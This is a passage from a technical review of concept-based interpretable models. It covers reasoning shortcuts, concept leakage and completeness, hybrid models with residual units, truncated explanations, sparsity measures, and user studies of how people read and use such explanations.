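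When the labels come from a different dataset, a more practical check is to train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of images apart by their features. This requires no concept labels for the new task. If the classifier's error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimated distance between the sets is $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is never wrong. On the artificial images, this distance had a correlation above 0.9 with the accuracy that concepts lost when moved from one set to the other.

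The models that supplied labels here learned mostly from natural images, so shapes on a white background may have been unusually hard for them. But the problem also occurs elsewhere. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compared three designs on three datasets and found that machine-made labels can differ considerably from expert ones, even when experts wrote the concept descriptions. The models it tested often predicted the right output from poor concepts.

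### Right answers from wrong concepts

Concepts can also get the wrong meaning when the predictor is a correct rule from the start. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) studies models in which a person supplies the rule and the encoder has to learn the concepts from the final answers. A *reasoning shortcut* is a set of wrong concepts from which the correct rule still produces the right answers.

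Suppose a model reads two handwritten digits and adds them, and every training pair contains one even and one odd digit. The encoder could learn to read each even digit as one higher and each odd digit as one lower. It would then read a 4 and a 7 as 5 and 6, which still add up to 11. Every training sum would be correct even though the encoder misread every digit. The sum would be wrong only when both digits are even or both are odd. For example, the model would read two 3s as 2 and 2 and answer 4 instead of 6.

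If the training set contains all the even–odd pairs, adding the example 3 + 3 = 6 removes this shortcut, because it forces the encoder to read a 3 as 3. The pairs of a 3 and an even digit then determine how it reads every even digit, and those determine how it reads the remaining odd ones.

With digits, a user could notice the mistake by looking at the display, but it is easier to miss in other tasks. A driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights will stop correctly for both. If someone then adds a rule that lets an ambulance pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may fail to stop for a pedestrian.

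Bortolotti and colleagues tested a version of the addition task with only some combinations of even digits and of odd digits. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of true items the model found. DeepProbLog, a system that joins a neural network to logical rules, scored 0.94 on the sums and 0.06 on the digits. A concept bottleneck model with 100 labelled examples, covering only four of the digits, scored 0.89 on the sums and 0.44 on the digits. The few concept labels helped, but the model still recognised the digits poorly.

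A designer can look for shortcuts before training anything. The researchers' program counts the ways to assign the concepts that keep all the training answers right, only one of which is intended. For the rule "all three concepts are present", there are six when the training data include every combination, because the concepts can swap places. For "an odd number of the three are present", there are 24, and with only one training example there are 192. Varied training data, additional tasks and separate processing of each object can reduce the number, but according to Bortolotti and colleagues the only general way to rule out shortcuts is to label the concepts.

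### Tracing a score back to the pixels

A designer can build an encoder whose scores break down exactly into contributions from the input, instead of testing a finished encoder from outside. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) do this for image classifiers in *FaCT* (Faithful Concept Traces). Each layer of their networks multiplies its input by a matrix and adds no constant. The matrix depends on the input, so the network can still compute complicated functions. For a given image, though, the matrices multiply out to a single matrix, and any number inside the network is an exact weighted sum of the pixel values.

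Between two layers, the researchers insert a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 or 16,384 learned concepts. Only the features it rebuilds from those concepts go on to the next layer, so the output has no route around them. Two sums then hold exactly for every image:

$$\text{concept activation}_k = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \text{contribution to concept } k, \qquad s_y = \sum_k \text{contribution of concept } k \text{ to class } y.$$

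The method reduced accuracy on ImageNet by less than three percentage points. When the researchers deleted concepts in order of their contributions, the class score fell faster than when they ordered the deletions by approximate measures of importance. In the earlier layers, part of that fall came from a few concepts that are active in every image and so explain little about any particular image.

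Even when pixel contributions add up exactly to an activation, they can fail to predict how it would change if the image changed, because the weights would change too. Suppose an activation is the product of two pixel values, 2 and 3, and the method divides the total of 6 equally between them. Setting either pixel to 0 removes all 6, although the method assigned each pixel only 3. Hiding the evidence is therefore still a useful test when the contributions add up exactly.

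Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also acknowledge that a trace can faithfully show where a concept's activation came from without the concept being interpretable. The autoencoder's concepts have to be named separately, and people found some of them hard to make sense of. An automatic naming method called one "flexible", although the concept responded to the limbs of athletes.

### A test procedure

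1. *Label a sample image by image.* Include images in which the named evidence is out of view and images with unusual combinations of concepts. For each concept, compute how often an image with it scores higher than an image without it, first across all classes and then within single classes. A "curved beak" score that only tracks the species can do well across classes but will be near 50% within them.
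2. *Hide the named evidence.* Then hide an equally large area elsewhere and an unrelated part. The score should fall much more in the first case. Record changes in the output as well, since an output that changes while the scores stay still points to a bypass.
3. *Swap the predictor and the concepts.* Give the scores to a predictor that uses the true meaning of each concept, either a known rule or one trained on true labels. A large loss of accuracy means that the usual predictor has adapted to something else. For a post hoc model, also compare its accuracy with that of the same number of random directions.
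4. *Check where the concept labels came from.* If they belong to other images, train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If a model produced them, look for errors that recur with the same background or object. If there are none, count the possible shortcuts or label some concepts by hand.

A concept that fails the second test may still be useful to the predictor, but it needs a different name. For example, "species usually has a curved beak" would accurately describe a score that the encoder computes from the plumage.

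## Deciding what to do when the concept set is incomplete

A model can pass all the checks described so far and still give poor answers because its concepts leave out something the output depends on. Its designer can then accept the lower accuracy, add concepts, let other information reach the predictor, or stop using a concept-based model for the task. The choice depends on how much is missing, so the designer should measure that first.

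### What completeness means

A concept set is complete for a task if, for someone who already knows the true concepts, the input holds no further information about the output. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this as

$$I(y; x \mid c) \approx 0.$$

A set of animal concepts without "scales" is incomplete for recognising reptiles, because the photograph still shows the scales.

Verghese and colleagues use a stricter condition, $H(y \mid c) = 0$, under which the concepts determine the output completely. The two conditions are related by

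$$H(y \mid c) = I(y; x \mid c) + H(y \mid x, c).$$

The last term is the uncertainty that remains even when the input is known, such as that caused by random errors in a radiologist's grades. Better concepts for the same x-ray can't reduce it.

Alshami and colleagues use the term "output completeness" for a different measure. They mask a model's concepts one after another, starting with those that affect the class score most, and track how performance changes. This shows whether the model's answers rest on a few of its own concepts, but not what those concepts miss.

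### Testing a concept set

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, advise designers to start by training several predictors on the true concept labels. They also suggest training an ordinary network as an upper bound. With one further comparison, which follows from the definition, the procedure is:

1. Fit a linear predictor to the true concepts and measure its accuracy on new data.
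2. Repeat this with a decision tree and then with larger and larger networks, until accuracy stops rising.
3. Train an ordinary network on the inputs alone. If it does badly too, the input may lack the necessary information.
4. Train a network on the inputs and the true concepts together. Its lead over the best predictor from step 2 estimates what the concepts leave out.

A designer who tries only a linear predictor can't tell whether low accuracy comes from a missing concept or an unsuitable predictor. Using images of simple shapes, Parisini and colleagues started with a task that a linear predictor solved perfectly from five true concepts. Accuracy fell to 75% when they removed two concepts, and to 81% when they kept all five but made the task non-linear. A more flexible predictor can recover only the accuracy lost to non-linearity.

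The results of step 1 are also worth comparing with those of the finished model. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* for two deliberately reduced concept sets, one with 22 of the 112 CUB concepts and the other with nine of the 85 concepts in a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

| Correct answers | 22 bird concepts | 9 animal concepts |
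|---|---|---|
| Linear predictor on true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Hard bottleneck model | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |

For the animals, perfect concept detection would improve the bottleneck model by only eight points and leave it far behind the ordinary network, so the main limit is the concept set. For the birds, perfect detection would add 37 points and put the model well ahead of the ordinary network, so most of its errors come from inaccurate concept scores. The bird set is still incomplete, because a model with 20 additional unnamed units exceeded 90% when given all 22 true concepts.

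This comparison weakens one of Espinosa Zarlenga's arguments. Models that use machine-generated concept sets perform worse than ordinary networks, and he infers from this that the sets are incomplete. But the bird model also performs worse than an ordinary network, and incompleteness is not the main reason.

CUB's class-level labels also make completeness look easier to achieve than it is, because the full set is complete by construction. Verghese and colleagues instead used image-level labels to build 80 sets of 50 concepts. For each set, they divided the prediction loss of a linear classifier that received the true concepts by the loss of one that knew only how common each species was. The ratio would be 0 if the concepts determined the species and 1 if they didn't help. The ratios ranged from 0.60 to 0.86, so even the best set left the linear classifier with most of its uncertainty, though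 a more flexible classifier might have lowered them.

### Accepting lower accuracy

In a strict bottleneck, the displayed scores determine every answer, so a person can find the reason for a mistake and correct it. If someone will check the concepts anyway, accuracy after corrections matters more than accuracy without them. In the bird example, a linear predictor given the correct values of all 22 concepts beats the unaided ordinary network by 20 points. Real users would gain less, because class-level labels include features that the photograph may not show.

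Without such a person, the loss of accuracy can be too large to accept. On the animals, the strict model gets nearly a third of the answers wrong, compared with 7.5% for the ordinary network. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people valued accuracy above interpretability.

### Adding concepts

Adding the right concept can restore accuracy without weakening the explanation. *Measuring What Matters* demonstrates this with pictures of two types of fictional robot, which differ partly in whether their feet are flat or pointy. Only six of the ten varieties of foot appeared in the training pictures, and one concept set listed those six separately. In the test pictures, 40% of the robots had a variety not on the list, so all their foot concepts were correctly marked absent. Even with every concept corrected, the bottleneck model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared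 with 92% of the others.

A set with one general concept for foot shape raised the 77% to 91%. With that set and correct concept values, the model reached 92% overall, compared with 88% for an ordinary network. A designer should therefore test completeness on data that resemble future use, and prefer concepts general enough to cover cases missing from the training data.

Asking a language model for more concepts takes less work but may not help. On the robots, a bottleneck model with concepts written by a language model had an accuracy of 72.7%. Replacing all its uncertain scores with true values reduced its accuracy to 64.1%. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers rounded the model's scores to 0 or 1, so the model had been relying on leakage. The extra concepts had given it more scores that could carry hidden information.

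A new concept can also change how a model represents the old ones. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies missing concepts that contradict the expected relation between known ones. In its example, someone who believes the Earth is flat navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles, and expects one to grow as the other shrinks. A diver who descends towards the Earth's centre gets closer to both poles. The navigator can reconcile the two distances only by adding a third concept, depth.

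The researchers multiply the signs of the three pairwise relations among three concepts and call the triple frustrated if the product is negative. This happens in sarcastic headlines, where positive and negative sentiment are inversely related but emotional intensity rises with both, so the signs are −, + and +.

They also derive the best accuracy that the known concepts allow in a simplified model, in which all relations are linear and the concepts are normally distributed:

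$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{T_1 + 2T_2 + T_3}{T_4 + \sigma^2}}.$$

$T_1$ is the strength of the signal in the known concepts, and $T_3$ is the part of the missing concepts' signal that the known ones can predict. $T_2$ is positive if these two signals agree and negative if they conflict. $T_4$ is the missing signal that the known concepts can't predict, and $\sigma^2$ is noise in the labels. With $T_1 = 4$, $T_3 = 1$ and a denominator of 3, accuracy is 82% if $T_2 = 1$ but 75% if $T_2 = -1$. The same amount of missing information therefore lowers accuracy more when it conflicts with the known concepts.

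In 600 simulated datasets, frustration made bottleneck models less accurate on both the concepts and the output. On the headlines and on a task of telling gulls from terns, adding the missing concept reduced the measured conflict between the other two. This evidence is thin because both results only just reached statistical significance ($p = 0.0488$), and the researchers chose the missing concept in advance, so the tests don't show that the method can find a concept nobody has thought of. Still, a designer who adds a concept should repeat the checks on the old ones, because their scores may have changed.

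### Allowing a remainder

If nobody can supply the missing concepts, the predictor can get the missing information from unnamed units or from extra information in the concept scores. Earlier work mostly treated this as a defect. In his 2026 defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model with an incomplete concept set needs leakage to be accurate, and that some of it is *benign*.

He splits the representation of each concept into a part $\bar{C}_i$, which changes when someone corrects the concept, and a residual part $R_i$, which doesn't. $R$ stands for all the residual parts together. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

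$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

$$\text{Localisation:}\quad I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

Here $\hat{C}_{-i}$ and $C_{-i}$ are the representations and true values of all the other concepts. Sufficiency means that the residual contains all the information about the output that is in the input but missing from the concepts. Localisation means that what a concept contributes to predicting the output is in the part that a correction changes. If the residual also contained a copy of "black wing", correcting the score would leave that copy unchanged.

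To encourage both, he adds a term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ to the training objective. This term is the output error after replacing all predicted concepts with their true values. With the true concepts given, only the residual can reduce this error, so training fills the residual with the information the concepts lack. He proves that, under idealised assumptions, minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ maximises $I(Y; R \mid C)$.

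He has no such proof for localisation. He argues that it arises because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the true value where the correction puts it is simpler than encoding the concept again elsewhere. As evidence, he trained an otherwise ordinary network with the new term, overwriting 22 of its units with true concept values. Although the network had no penalty for getting concepts wrong, it learned to respond to corrections. An image with a concept scored higher on that concept's unit than one without it about 81% of the time.

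The main test uses 22 CUB concepts. A *hybrid* model, which has 500 unnamed units besides the 22 named ones, identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck model, the leak-free comparison. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, scoring 93.7% and 93.9% respectively on the same ranking measure. The hybrid's accuracy was also higher when averaged over all stages of correcting the concepts, from none to all 22.

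Both models have linear predictors, so he compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.31 of the five with the leak-free model. Two leak-free models with different random seeds shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ shared only 2.01 with the leak-free model. He asks why researchers shouldn't call the hybrid interpretable if they call the leak-free model interpretable.

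### What the top five weights leave out

The overlap is good evidence that the training term makes the hybrid rank the named concepts much as a leak-free model does. But the comparison covers only five of each species' 522 weights. Suppose the five largest weights are 1.0 and belong to concepts with scores of 1, while each of the 500 unnamed units has a weight of 0.1. The five concepts contribute 5 in total, and the unnamed units contribute 50 if they all have values of 1. Even if the units' values vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, their total contribution will typically be about $0.1 \times \sqrt{500} \approx 2.2$ above or below zero, which could easily determine which of two similar species the model predicts.

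Comparing weights also assumes that the units have similar scales. Named scores lie between 0 and 1, but unnamed units are unbounded. An unnamed unit with a value of 100 contributes 10 even if its weight is only 0.1.

The unnamed units seem to matter a great deal, since the accuracy figures imply that the hybrid is right, and the leak-free model wrong, on at least 25.7% of the photographs. Some of this difference may come from training, because the hybrid's predictor learned from predicted scores and the leak-free model's from true labels. Debot and Marra's test would measure the units' effect directly by fixing the 500 units at their average values and counting how many of the hybrid's answers change.

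Espinosa Zarlenga anticipates part of this objection, replying that even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions when concepts are incomplete. It's true that 22 concepts may not determine the bird's actual species. But the leak-free model's displayed scores do determine the answer it gives, whether or not that answer is correct. The hybrid's displayed scores don't determine its answer, so someone who chooses the hybrid loses part of the explanation for the model's answer.

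The practical case for a hybrid is stronger. A hybrid can use a radiologist's observation that there are bone spurs, and its accuracy doesn't fall sharply when the concept list is short. Experts also explain their judgements only partly.

### Giving up the concept-based approach

Parisini and colleagues instead advise treating the task as "not amenable to a concept-based approach given the dataset at hand" if even very flexible predictors can't reach the required accuracy from the true concepts and no more labelled concepts are available.

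An incomplete concept set can make a model's explanations misleading. For example, a model might recommend cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts that pathologists routinely extract, such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which these concepts don't reveal. In training, the model may learn to encode clues about the spread in its concept scores. A doctor who sees "high grade" then can't check the real reason for the recommendation. Correcting the grade may also alter these clues and so change the treatment for reasons unrelated to the grade.

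In such a case, showing no concepts may be safer than showing a few that seem to justify the decision. The model might still be useful for a narrower task, such as reporting the tumour grade and leaving treatment decisions to doctors who know the rest of the case.

A separate remainder keeps the clue out of the grade score, but Parisini and colleagues warn that the model may rely on the remainder so heavily that it bypasses the concepts. They also say there is still no general method for interpreting unknown concepts and including them safely in high-risk uses. *Measuring What Matters* reports another problem, which arises with new data. On the robots with unlisted feet, a Concept Embedding Model's vectors contained the foot shape, but in a form that a predictor trained on the six listed varieties couldn't read reliably. With this concept set, none of the tested models that let extra information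 through beat the ordinary network, even after perfect corrections.

### When a correct correction does harm

Verghese and colleagues prove that the two conditions for benign leakage, localisation and sufficiency, don't make corrections safe. Correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

House prices can illustrate their construction. A balcony adds 1 to the price and a sea view adds 10, but only "balcony" is a named concept. The remainder stores 1 if the balcony score and the sea view differ, and 0 if they match. The predictor works out the sea view by comparing the remainder with the balcony score.

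Suppose a house has both a balcony and a sea view, so the correct price is 11. The encoder wrongly scores "balcony" as 0, so the remainder is 1. The predictor infers a sea view and predicts 10. A user then correctly changes "balcony" to 1. The remainder is still 1, so the predictor now infers that there is no sea view and predicts 1, which increases the error from 1 to 10.

The proof shows only that this can happen. To see how often something similar happens, the researchers trained hybrid models on their 80 CUB concept sets and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average output error, but in 91.2% of the orders the error at some point rose above its level before any correction. Adding their penalty for harmful steps lowered this share to 51.4%.

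The percentages overstate the problem because they count every increase, however small. The largest average increase along the way was 0.0054 with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ alone and 0.0004 with the added penalty. But these are averages over many photographs, and a doctor needs the correction to work for an individual patient.

Marcou and colleagues address the cause with a model that learns how the concepts and the unnamed units vary together, and updates the units when someone corrects a concept. The training term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ was still necessary, because without it, correcting the concepts hardly affected accuracy in a model with 500 unnamed units.

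Both sides agree that real concept sets are often incomplete, that a strict bottleneck then loses accuracy, and that an uncontrolled remainder can make the concepts irrelevant. Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't claim that all leakage is harmless, and Parisini and colleagues accept that some may be tolerable, depending on the use. They differ mainly on what to do by default. For a bird guide, a hybrid trained with both terms is reasonable. For the biopsy model, the case for a hybrid is weak, because the doctor needs to check precisely the information that the named concepts leave out.

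### Reporting the remainder

A partial explanation can state how much the named concepts contributed, how much came from elsewhere, and whether the concepts alone would have led to the same answer. If the remainder enters the class score as a separate term, it can have its own row in the display, measured from its average value like any concept. Suppose the named concepts in the room model, together with the constant, favour living room over bedroom by 1.08. The appropriate wording then depends on the remainder:

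| Named concepts | Remainder | Total | What the display can state |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.08 | +0.40 | +1.48 | Living room. The named concepts favour it, and so does unexplained information. |
| +1.08 | −0.60 | +0.48 | Living room. The named concepts outweigh unexplained information that favours bedroom. |
| +1.08 | −1.50 | −0.42 | Bedroom. The named concepts favour living room, and unexplained information reversed the answer. |

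The explanation "Bedroom, because there is a bed" would be false in the last case, even if the photograph contains a bed. With more than two classes, the display should present the concepts as sufficient only if the chosen class still scores higher than every other class when the remainder is left out.

What the concepts leave out often matters for some classes and not for others. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* measures how much each class's side channel varies across a set of clothing pictures. The side channel varied little for trousers, which the concepts identify fully, but a lot for shirts and T-shirts, which they don't. A designer can publish these measurements for each class so that users know in advance which answers the named concepts can account for.

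Removing the remainder to make the report look complete can reduce the model's accuracy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports the results of training a language model without its remainder term. Concepts then accounted for 100% of the model's internal state by construction, but accuracy on a test of choosing plausible sentence endings fell from about 0.36 to 0.31. The researchers kept the remainder and noted that the 100% figure didn't indicate a better decomposition.

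An explanation can show the remainder in its own row only if the model keeps it separate from the named concepts. Concept Embedding Models and leaky soft models mix the two. For these models, a designer can report how often the answer changes when the extra information is fixed or rounded away, but can't tell a user exactly how much of a particular answer the named concepts explain. A designer who expects to need a remainder should therefore give it its own units and keep the named scores as free of leakage as possible.

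## Testing whether people can read and use the explanation

An explanation can account for every part of an output and still be too long to use, as with the linear bird predictor and its 22,400 weights. Designers can shorten the explanation by training a predictor that uses fewer concepts, or by keeping the long predictor and displaying only part of its sum. The two explanations may look identical on a screen, but the second can omit most of what determined the output.

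### Training a shorter predictor

Most designers shorten a linear predictor by adding a penalty on its weights. In their label-free model, Oikarinen and colleagues used the *elastic net*, which minimises

$$\sum_i L_Y\big(W c^{(i)} + b,\ y^{(i)}\big) + \mu \Big[ \alpha \sum_{y,j} |w_{yj}| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} \sum_{y,j} w_{yj}^2 \Big].$$

Here $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\alpha$ divides it between the absolute values and the squares of the weights. With $\alpha = 0.99$, nearly all of the penalty is on absolute values, which makes many weights exactly zero. The slope of this penalty stays the same however small the weight is, so a weight becomes nonzero only if that improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty. A penalty on squares has little effect on a tiny weight because its slope shrinks along with the weight.

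Oikarinen and colleagues adjusted the strength of the penalty until each class kept 25 to 35 nonzero weights. Their ImageNet model kept 34,550 of its 4.5 million weights, and its accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 74.1% without the penalty. The penalty lowered accuracy more on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, from 48.3% to 43.7%, but did not lower it on the CUB bird dataset.

A short list for each class still leaves many concepts at work in a single photograph, because different classes use different concepts. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, counted them and found that the label-free ImageNet model used 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts for an average photograph. They added a gate that selects concepts separately for each input:

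$$\pi_j(x) = \max\big(0,\ c_j(x) - o_j\big).$$

The model learns a threshold $o_j$ for each concept, and any concept that scores below its threshold drops out for every class. A second penalty, on the gate's outputs, keeps the number of remaining concepts low. On ImageNet, an average of 21 out of 3,000 concepts remained, and accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 79.6% without the gate. On the birds, 81 of 200 remained, which is still a lot to read. The concepts also have no names, since an algorithm extracts them from the network's features, so someone has to look at example images and work out what each one stands for.

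### Comparing models of the same length

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proposed a measure of length called the *number of effective concepts*, or NEC. It is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{y=1}^{C} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[w_{yj} \neq 0\big],$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. If all 112 bird concepts connect to every species, the NEC is 112. To reach a chosen value, Srivastava and colleagues start with a very strong penalty, relax it step by step until the predictor has about the right number of weights, and then remove the smallest ones left over.

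Accuracy depends heavily on this number. The table shows the label-free model at different lengths. The first row comes from Srivastava and colleagues and the others from Oikarinen and colleagues, who used the same kinds of underlying network.

| Nonzero weights per class | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.3% | 53.5% |
| 25 to 35 | 72.0% | 74.3% |
| No sparsity penalty | 74.1% | 74.3% |
| Ordinary network | 76.1% | 76.7% |

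Comparing models with different numbers of weights per class can therefore be misleading. Srivastava and colleagues' model, VLG-CBM, reached 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet with five weights per class. That is only about one percentage point better than the label-free model with 25 to 35 weights, but 13 points better than the label-free model with five. Using equal numbers also matters because a predictor with enough weights can be accurate even with random concepts.

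A low NEC reduces that problem without removing it. On CUB, a layer of random concepts still classified 68.9% of the birds correctly at an NEC of 5. VLG-CBM reached 75.8%, but De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, traced that result to how it labels its training images. VLG-CBM uses an object detector to look only for concepts that a language model has listed for the photograph's class, so a concept label can reveal the class. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, such as "bird pizza", VLG-CBM came close to the ordinary network's accuracy using one or two of them per prediction. An explanation can therefore be short enough to read easily and still use concepts that don't describe the bird.

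### Showing five terms of a long sum

In an invented example, a room model has 105 concepts, and its display lists the five largest contributions to the difference between the living room and bedroom scores.

| Concepts | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|
| Five largest | +0.9, +0.8, +0.7, +0.6, +0.5 |
| Sum of the five largest | +3.5 |
| 100 others, −0.04 each | −4.0 |
| Total | −0.5 |

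The model predicts "bedroom", but all five displayed concepts favour living room. If the display also omitted negative terms, as some do, nobody could tell from it that anything was missing. The display would be complete for a predictor trained to use only those five concepts. Deleting the other hundred weights after training would also make it complete, but would change the prediction to "living room".

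Srivastava and colleagues measured how often this happens on CUB by deleting all but the five largest weights for each species and counting how many predictions changed. The share was 49% in the label-free model, and 81% and 98% in LaBo and LM4CV, two other models that had no limit on NEC. It was 0.12% in VLG-CBM, which was trained for an NEC of 5. The test keeps the largest weights for a species, whereas most displays show the largest contributions for a photograph, so the percentages don't apply exactly to those displays. They are still large enough that anyone showing a top five should first check whether those five concepts alone give the same prediction.

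The simplest remedy is to add a row for the sum of the omitted terms. That sum can mislead when large positive and negative terms cancel to nearly zero, so the display should also give the sum of their absolute values. In the example, that sum is 4.0, more than half of the overall 7.5.

### Concepts from the model's own features

De Santis and colleagues, working partly at MIT, developed a method that shortens explanations by choosing better concepts. Their reasoning is that a list from an expert or a language model may include concepts that the data don't show or that don't help with the task. (One list for skin lesions contained "warm to the touch".) A network that already performs the task must have learned useful features, so they take the concepts from there:

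1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the network's internal features and discard units that rarely respond.
2. For each remaining unit, GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, and proposes a name. It may not use the name of a class.
3. GPT-4.1 then marks the concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images, 25 at a time.
4. The researchers train a new concept layer on these labels, freeze it, and fit a linear predictor with an elastic-net penalty.

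They don't use the autoencoder's units directly because a proposed name is only a guess about what a unit responds to. Training on the labels makes each score match its name more closely. But the labels are far from perfect. In a test on CUB's own attributes, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human workers 69% of the time. Agreement was 74% when it saw one image at a time, but that would have cost 25 times as much. Some of the disagreement comes from the workers' errors.

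To control length, De Santis and colleagues use the *number of contributing concepts* (NCC). For one image and one class, they sort the contributions by absolute size and count how many it takes to reach 95% of the total. The NCC is the average count over all images and classes. In the example with 105 concepts, the total is 7.5 and 95% of it is 7.125, so the count is 96. Under NCC, unlike NEC, a class can draw on many concepts as long as each image needs only a few. For example, a model may need different concepts to recognise a whole pineapple in a field and a peeled one on a plate.

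The table shows accuracy at an NCC of 5, then, after the slash, the average accuracy over six NCC values from 5 to 30. The VLG-CBM results come from a corrected version that checks every concept on every image, which took too much computation to run on ImageNet.

| Model | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | 58.1 / 71.1 | 61.4 / 67.6 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| VLG-CBM, corrected | 69.1 / 72.3 | 64.6 / 72.6 | – |
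| De Santis and colleagues | 73.7 / 74.2 | 72.8 / 75.5 | 72.2 / 73.6 |
| Ordinary network | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |

The new method loses little accuracy when explanations become short, though the ordinary network is still three to seven points more accurate at an NCC of 5. Longer explanations bring back leakage. On CUB, once the NCC reached about 10, the model performed barely better with real concepts than with random words.

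The five-concept limit is an average, although MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes the method as using "only five concepts for each prediction". Some predictions need more, and the average includes classes the model didn't choose. The bird model with an NCC of 5 still has nonzero weights on 271 of its 278 concepts. In one published example, the five largest contributions to the class "bridegroom" add up to 9.48 and the other 2,643 concepts add 0.26, so showing only those five leaves out little. A team that needs a nearly complete explanation for every prediction has to check each one.

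### How many concepts people can handle

Five is a convenient number, but it doesn't come from an experiment with readers. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to find a limit on the number of concepts. The researchers recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw photographs of scenes with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which were present. The page used these marks to compute scores for four classes, and participants guessed which class the model had chosen. The fourth group saw ten example images for each class and no concepts.

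| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's output predicted | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 |

For the concept groups, the third column shows how often the participant's marks gave the highest score to the class the model chose. The researchers used only images for which correct marks led to the model's answer, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. Participants didn't have to do the arithmetic, but they still got a third of the answers wrong because they missed concepts or marked ones that weren't there. The advantage over example images was at most five points, and individual results varied so much (the standard deviations were 22 to 30 points) that it could easily be due to chance.

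Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a maximum of 32 concepts, based mostly on what participants said they wanted after seeing that longer explanations matched the model more often: 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Participants' performance would support a lower limit, since recognition had already dropped by ten points at 16 concepts. The results also apply more to checking concept scores than to reading them, because most concept-based models supply the scores and users need to recognise the concepts only when checking whether the scores are right.

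### Liking an explanation

Many evaluations ask people whether an explanation seems good. Oikarinen and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers pairs of explanations for 350 ImageNet photographs and asked which was more reasonable. Each explanation listed the five concepts with the largest positive contributions, without numbers. In 64% of the ratings, workers preferred the label-free model's explanation to that of an ordinary network whose units had automatically generated names. Excluding workers who gave inconsistent answers raised this to 74%.

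Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the label-free model with a version that had no sparsity penalty. The workers had hardly any preference, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the sparse model. The researchers suggest that the two models often have similar top five concepts, but that these account for 60 to 70% of the decision in the sparse model and only a few per cent in the other. The workers couldn't see this difference. They found a list that left out nearly the whole computation about as reasonable as one that covered most of it, so ratings of this kind can't replace the checks on truncated displays.

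The study also used only photographs that all the models had classified correctly, so it didn't test whether the explanations would help someone notice a mistake.

### Making better decisions

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far of how people use concept explanations. It reports two experiments with 705 people in total, after exclusions. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the second, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person classified ten items without feedback, and the model was right about eight of them.

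Both models had six concepts and a linear predictor trained on true concept labels. The display coloured the concepts the model detected and left the rest grey. It didn't show weights or contributions. Each participant was in one of four groups, and the table gives the percentage of items they classified correctly.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Model's answer | 81 | 79 |
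| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and concepts the user can change | 83 | 83 |

Seeing the concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy over seeing the answer alone in either experiment. The model alone would have scored 80%, so people who had its help did about as well as if they had accepted every answer. For the sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than people without any support, while the group that saw only the answer did not. This is only weak evidence that the concepts helped, because the difference between 79% and 82% could be chance.

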